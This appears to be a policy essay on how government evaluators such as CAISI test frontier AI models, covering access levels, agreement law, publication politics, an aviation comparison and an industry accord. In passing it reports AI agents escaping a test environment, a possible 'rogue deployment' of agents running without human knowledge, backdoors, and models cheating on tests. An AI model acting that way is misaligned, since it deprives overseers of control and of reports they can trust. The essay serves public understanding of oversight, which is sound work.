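Although outsiders can download GLM-5.2, CAISI still used some of what the developers had supplied. It followed their recommended settings, and a prompt that Z.ai had published raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. For the tests of ability, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose system-level safeguards were off. The public versions of those models have the safeguards on, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison. They also cannot run PortBench, but they can do their own tests of GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2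 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of cyber tests that the company ran on its own copy of the model.

Testing downloaded weights has four main limits. First, it happens after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download, and Z.ai could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

CAISI didn't query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and warned that testing them might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards.

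An evaluator also can't tell from the weights which data the developer used, what incidents it has seen or whether it is keeping a stronger model to itself. NIST asks the centre to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. The weights help with that, but a list of the training data would help too.

Finally, anyone who runs a copy of GLM-5.2 can alter its weights and get around the safeguards altogether. CAISI did not test versions with the built-in refusals removed, so its safeguard results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by writing prompts.

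### How much access an audit needs

Much outside testing of closed models still relies on black-box access, which means testers can only query the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this access is too weak for a proper audit. It recommends giving auditors white-box access to the weights and the model's internal activity, as well as "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

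Part of their argument is that a sample of conversations can cover very little. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 1,000 dangerous ones.

Attackers search for failures deliberately, and white-box access lets testers do the same more efficiently. Testers who have the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful reply, while black-box testers have to guess. They can train the model further to see whether it has an ability it normally refuses to show. They can also look inside it for backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner does, or for signs that a reply does not reflect what the model has computed.

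Evaluators need information about the company, as well as access to its models, to answer some questions. In METR's pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and private details of how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. That conclusion depends on the companies' monitoring and security as much as on the models' abilities.

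Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about what they share. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model indefinitely without the company's filters, and storing the weights in more places gives thieves more opportunities. Details of the safeguards could help attackers, and documents may contain trade secrets or customers' private data. For reasons like these, Microsoft's framework requires outside evaluators to meet security standards. METR itself thinks it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for secrets disclosed by accident.

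UK AISI's recent security problems strengthen the objection, because an evaluator that asks for a company's most valuable files has to show it can protect them. However, those problems involved agents that got out of a test environment, and no public account mentions stolen weights.

Casper and colleagues suggest that testers could use internal data through a controlled interface, work at the developer's site, or accept legal penalties for leaks. In the September 2025 collaborations, UK AISI and CAISI had more than a plain query interface, since they also saw classifier scores, internal reasoning and partly disabled defences. Neither company's account mentions handing over weights. Evaluators could probably get much of the benefit of deeper access without keeping a copy of the model.

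Deeper access can also mean less confidentiality for the evaluator. The version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that let METR see the model's reasoning did not come with "zero data retention", a promise that OpenAI would keep no record of what METR sent. An evaluator with secret questions may therefore have to choose between seeing how the model reasons and keeping the questions from the developer.

Weights are also of limited use if evaluators don't study them. CAISI had GLM-5.2's complete weights, but its tests mostly consisted of giving the model tasks or prompts and scoring what it did. Access to a company's staff and records may sometimes be more useful than the weights, particularly when the main concern is how the company trained or monitored a model.

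### What evaluators can check

Evaluators can check some of what a developer supplies without relying on its honesty. They can rerun its published tests, compare the tested model with the product on sale, and try larger budgets. If they have the files, they can also compare digital fingerprints.

Evaluators can only partly check other material that the developer supplies. If a version with reduced safeguards answers every dangerous question, testers know that it no longer refuses, but they cannot be sure that it is as capable as the original. Reasoning traces can show that a model cheated, but traces with no sign of cheating are weaker evidence that it didn't. Testers can notice when a document contradicts itself or the logs, but a consistent document may still leave out an inconvenient experiment.

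Negative statements, such as OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no evidence against METR's main results, are the hardest to verify. If the company says it ran a particular test, it can show the evaluator the record. But to confirm that no contrary evidence exists, the evaluator would have to search everything the company knows, including what its staff have never written down. Interviews, whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements would make such assurances more credible, but evaluators would still have to take them partly on trust.

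OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that outside evaluations disclose their set-up and the checks on their results. Microsoft and CAISI could add a list of every statement that CAISI accepted without verification, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Readers could then see which conclusions depend on each statement.

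## Who decides what is tested and what is published

Even if CAISI could check everything Microsoft supplied, someone would still have to decide which risks to test, what counts as a pass and which results to publish. The legal form of an agreement settles some of these questions in advance.

### Memoranda, CRADAs and legal powers

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what the parties intend to do. It usually isn't binding, so the government has no contract to enforce if a developer stops supplying models. A CRADA is a contract that gives each side rights over what the two contribute and invent, but the developer still has to agree to it. A regulator with binding legal power can demand a model or a document without the developer's agreement and punish a refusal. CAISI has no such power, so it works through agreements.

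Congress set the rules for CRADAs in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. The federal laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay its partner. The partner may contribute all of these as well as money, which the laboratory can use to hire people for the project who don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. A company could therefore legally pay for government scientists to work on tests of its own models. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft does this.

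If an employee of the partner makes an invention alone, the partner can keep it but normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use it. If a government employee made or helped make the invention, the laboratory may license or transfer the rights, but it must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence in a field agreed in advance. The government keeps a licence in this case too. In exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can make the partner license the invention to others.

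These rules suit a new sensor better than a set of test questions, which usually isn't an invention. The statute doesn't specify who owns a jointly written dataset. NIST explains that each party may own the intellectual property its employees create, which suggests that each would own the questions its employees write. But works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so CAISI would have to protect its share of the questions mainly by keeping them secret. The contract would also need to cover who may copy, change or withdraw questions, because the statute doesn't.

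The secrecy rules depend on where the information came from. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the partner, and the statute sets no end date for this ban. The laboratory may keep results of the joint research confidential for up to five years, but only if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the partner. The agency can extend this to 30 years in total for information, such as nuclear technology, that might reasonably need longer to reach the market.

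While this protection lasts, it can exempt the results from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records. NIST describes a stricter practice, in which it may protect CRADA results for up to a year if its lead researcher thinks this appropriate. It withholds publication for up to five years only in extraordinary cases, when the laboratory's director approves and NIST finds this to be in the public interest.

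Suppose Microsoft and CAISI had a CRADA and finished a dataset in January 2027. The agreement could shield the questions from FOIA requests until January 2032, or later if the agency approved a longer period. After that, CAISI would need another ground for refusing a request, such as classification. Five years is too short to protect a question that would still help someone make a weapon, but it is a very long time to withhold a score, because hardly anyone would be using the tested model by 2032. The protection is optional, so the partners could agree to keep the questions secret and publish the scores immediately.

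### Three agreements compared

Scale AI's partnership with CAISI, which produced DualChem, is a CRADA. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale had the expertise and capacity to build good tests, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring people together. He thought the government had to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. He hoped the project would become a "blueprint" for such work, though it would be more useful as one if the agreement's terms on ownership and publication were public.

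CAISI has a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for testing AI on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. Both parties are federal bodies, so neither has a product to protect. But if agencies come to rely on CAISI's methods when they choose software, a company that helps CAISI design tests will have a commercial reason to care how those tests work.

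The British government has published the full text of one of its agreements, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The parties are Google and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI. Google DeepMind will give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The two sides also agree to explore a version of Google's Gemini for government departments, so the department that tests Google's models is also a possible customer for them. Under the memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future bids, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in procurement. These terms are sensible, but the memorandum isn't legally binding.

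UK AISI signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the partners would publish joint reports. They listed three subjects: monitoring models' reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects, and its effects on the economy. Of these, UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the monitoring of reasoning and the economic effects among the initial areas. The difference may not be significant, but it shows that outsiders can learn little about a research agenda from two announcements.

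| | Scale AI and CAISI | GSA and CAISI | Google DeepMind and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | CRADA | MOU | One MOU with DSIT and one with UK AISI |
| Legally binding | Yes | Not stated | No, for the DSIT memorandum |
| Length | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months, for the DSIT memorandum |
| Main purpose | Building tests | Testing methods for federal agencies | Model access, joint research and public services |
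| Publication | Scale has announced results, but the terms are not public | Guidelines and tools for agencies | Joint reports planned, with no public rule for disagreements |

Microsoft's agreement with CAISI may not take any of these forms. NIST and Microsoft both call it only an agreement. Microsoft's announcement has a heading about "cooperative research", which resembles the legal name of a CRADA, but the phrase is too common to show that the agreement is one. NIST has other options, including a type of agreement that allows a two-way exchange of materials and information but no money from the partner and no option to license NIST's share of an invention. If Microsoft's agreement isn't a CRADA, the special five-year protection for results doesn't apply, and FOIA's ordinary exemptions would determine what the public could obtain.

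### Influence without false data

A company can affect the outcome of a test without anyone reporting a false number. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of questions on cyberattacks, chemistry and manipulation, and a model gives dangerous help on 30%, 10% and 5% of them. The average is 15%, but it would have been 7.5% if the partners had left out cyberattacks because they were too hard to score. With all three subjects included, the model passes if the limit is an average of 20%, but fails if each subject has to be below 20%. If the partners publish only the results on chemistry and manipulation, every published figure is true, but readers don't learn that the model gave dangerous help on 30% of the cyberattack questions.

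In Scale's case, the government chose chemistry, so the company could not steer the work towards a subject that suited it. This safeguard covers only the first of these decisions. A joint dataset would also not set the pass mark. CAISI and Microsoft might agree that a model scored 60%, but under Microsoft's framework the company decides whether the evidence as a whole amounts to a "high" risk.

Governments have agendas too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's mandate does concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons. This is a defensible use of a small budget, because other bodies can study discrimination in hiring software but few can study nerve agents. Even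 so, a model that does well in CAISI's tests may have problems outside that mandate.

NIST's industry consortium has changed direction more openly. It launched in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 partners. The National reported that NIST later dropped "safety" from the name and turned the group towards innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Its members will probably spend less time on ways AI could cause harm, even if they measure as carefully as before.

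### What CAISI publishes about American models

CAISI has published much more about individual Chinese models than about American ones. Its public work includes detailed assessments of DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. In late 2024 the two institutes published reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but CAISI appears to have published no comparable report on an American model since. It has not published most of the evaluations it had completed by May 2026.

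The reports on Chinese models include American models' scores for comparison. But readers can learn what CAISI found when it tested an American company's unreleased model only if the company chooses to describe the findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025.

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. But CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Either the order didn't cover Chinese models, officials made exceptions, or the report was partly wrong.

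The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. "Stopped publishing" was too broad, at least by the end of November, when NIST released the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift. Guidance on methods is useful, but readers can't learn from it how a particular company's model performed.

The administration has given no clear public reason for the difference, and the White House didn't respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. There are plausible innocent explanations. CAISI can download a Chinese model and publish its findings without anyone's permission, whereas its work on an unreleased American model may involve trade secrets or flaws that the company has not yet fixed. Its mandate also includes studying adversaries' systems. But the mandate includes defending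 American industry as well, and a body that publishes its rivals' weaknesses and keeps its partners' weaknesses private will look partial even if every test was fair. Publishing a short report once a company has fixed the flaws would remove much of the suspicion.

### Money, people and roles

In February 2026, Microsoft joined OpenAI in funding UK AISI's Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and that the fund totalled more than £27 million, but included no figure for Microsoft. The fund was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

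Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warned in the same article against depending too much on foreign technology companies. But Civo competes with Microsoft, and his main concern was who controls Britain's data and infrastructure. The money also goes to research grants rather than to tests of Microsoft's models, so it is weak evidence of bias in UK AISI's evaluations. It does give the institute one more reason to stay on good terms with a company it tests, and publishing the amount would help outsiders judge how strong that reason is.

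People also move between the evaluators and the developers. Reuters reported that Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI under President Biden, has since joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreement with Microsoft in May and resigned in July after three months in the job. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

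The CRADA statute addresses part of this problem by requiring agencies that use CRADAs to review their standards of conduct and make sure they cover likely conflicts, including cases where present or former employees negotiate such agreements. But that review doesn't help an agency find experts on frontier models who have never worked for a company that makes them. There are few such people, and excluding everyone else would leave CAISI knowing less about the models it tests. Burns's removal also suggests that the administration judges ties to some companies more harshly than others, since it had by then fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

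CAISI's official role also brings it close to companies. The Commerce Secretary made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. To do that job well, CAISI needs companies to want to contact it, but as an evaluator it sometimes has to give them unwelcome findings. The centre also has to please the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened or suppressed, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

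### The case for cooperation

The best defence of these arrangements is that without them there may be no pre-release testing. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and can't train its own frontier model to practise on. If it refused to work with developers, it could only test each model after release, using the version sold to the public.

As Microsoft argues, cooperation also lets each side draw on what the other knows. It gives evaluators time to correct a mistake, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

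An evaluator needs a company's engineers to explain the software and may need their help to write good questions, but the company doesn't have to choose the pass mark or be able to veto an unfavourable report. A developer may say it won't cooperate without a veto. If testing is voluntary, the government then has to decide how much independence to give up in exchange for access. That bargain would be easier to judge if its terms were public.

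### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a government can rely too heavily on a company's staff. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer. From 2009, a unit of employees paid and managed by Boeing could approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. After false readings from that sensor, two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

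The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in February 2021 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system and indicated that MCAS would rarely operate, so the FAA didn't concentrate on it. Boeing later gave the software much more power to move the tail. Some FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not. The FAA delegated the safety assessment to Boeing and didn't fully understand it until after the first crash. Much of the failure came from the FAA's view of what was worth examining, which it had based largely on Boeing's description.

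The US House transportation committee, in its final report of September 2020, also examined the position of the employees who acted for the FAA. It obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee concluded that the arrangement had inherent conflicts of interest.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers from interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA must also review the important assumptions behind certain critical features before it delegates certification of those features. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that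 Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, because managers could still affect employees' pay and risk of being laid off.

The comparison with CAISI is useful but limited. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, and airlines could not have flown it without a certificate. Microsoft doesn't need CAISI's approval to release a model, so CAISI has no approval to withhold or delegate. Aviation also had detailed safety standards and decades of accident investigations, whereas researchers still disagree about what a model's high score on a chemistry test means. Finally, Boeing benefited from gaps in oversight, but it also admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and no one has accused Microsoft of anything similar.

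Letting a developer describe which parts of its system are new or important carries the same risk here. If Microsoft told CAISI that an update was minor, CAISI should rerun some of the dangerous-capability tests anyway. It should also be able to speak to Microsoft's engineers without their managers present, and Microsoft should protect any who raise concerns.

### Government-only tests

The most direct way to limit a developer's influence is to write the tests without its involvement. NIST's AITE program already withholds its questions from the companies that submit models, though Kelley (2026) noted in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it covers only selected areas. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It also tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyberattack capability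 to determine which models the request covers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and also makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and suitable staff and don't depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would add time and cost, but it would give the NSA competent outside criticism.

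A government-only test can be free of industry influence and still give the public no way to judge whether it was any good. The administration finished its testing framework by early August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose whether a company took part. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under FOIA and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

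### Disclosure and a right to publish

Disclosing who wrote, checked and paid for a test takes little effort and doesn't reveal its questions. For now, such disclosure is mostly voluntary. Epoch AI began disclosing OpenAI's role in FrontierMath only after a public dispute. The CRADA statute requires each agency to keep a record of its agreements, but not to publish them. Microsoft and CAISI could go further and commit to listing the subjects they considered and rejected, and every organisation that contributed questions, money or staff. Readers would then know where to look for bias, but not how much there was.

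The contract could go further by giving the evaluator a right to publish. The company could have, say, 30 days to remove trade secrets from a draft and fix any dangerous flaws it describes. The evaluator could then publish even if the company disagreed with the conclusions. No public document shows that CAISI has such a right with Microsoft. UK AISI and Google DeepMind plan joint publications, but if both partners must sign a report, either can delay it.

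This remedy protects an evaluator only from the developer. If the reports about CAISI are right, the government ordered it to stop publishing, and a clause in a contract with Microsoft could not have prevented that. Protecting evaluators from political pressure would require something else, such as a law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time.

### Independent auditors under the White House accord

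On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore places no legal or moral obligation on Microsoft.

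Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everything. The auditor's task is therefore to examine the controls rather than to measure how dangerous a model is, though an auditor can hardly judge them without some idea of the danger.

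The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

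Business Today's *Trump's AI push* reports that companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and that they face no penalties for failing to comply. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord that sets these rules.

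The choice of auditors may also be political. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified groups because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. If companies avoid those groups to please the White House, they may end up with auditors who know more about accounting controls than about models that cheat on tests.

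The accord has some value. Six major companies have publicly accepted outside review as an expectation, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. But several of the companies were already doing some of this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One good role would be for CAISI to test a sample of the evaluators' conclusions, but no such plan is public.

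### The EU's power to evaluate models

Of these remedies, only the European Union's is binding. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, including those from American companies. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Systemic risks are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole.

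The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

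A developer can't end testing under Article 92 by withdrawing, as it can with CAISI's testing. But the power mainly covers models on the European market, so it may come too late to catch a danger before release and may not reach a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Office also needs staff who can recognise a workable chemical attack, and it must compete for them with the companies it supervises. The Act protects trade secrets and doesn't oblige the Commission to publish every evaluation. The Commission also couldn't use Article 92 to obtain CAISI's private test questions, because the power applies to companies that provide models, not to foreign governments that test them.
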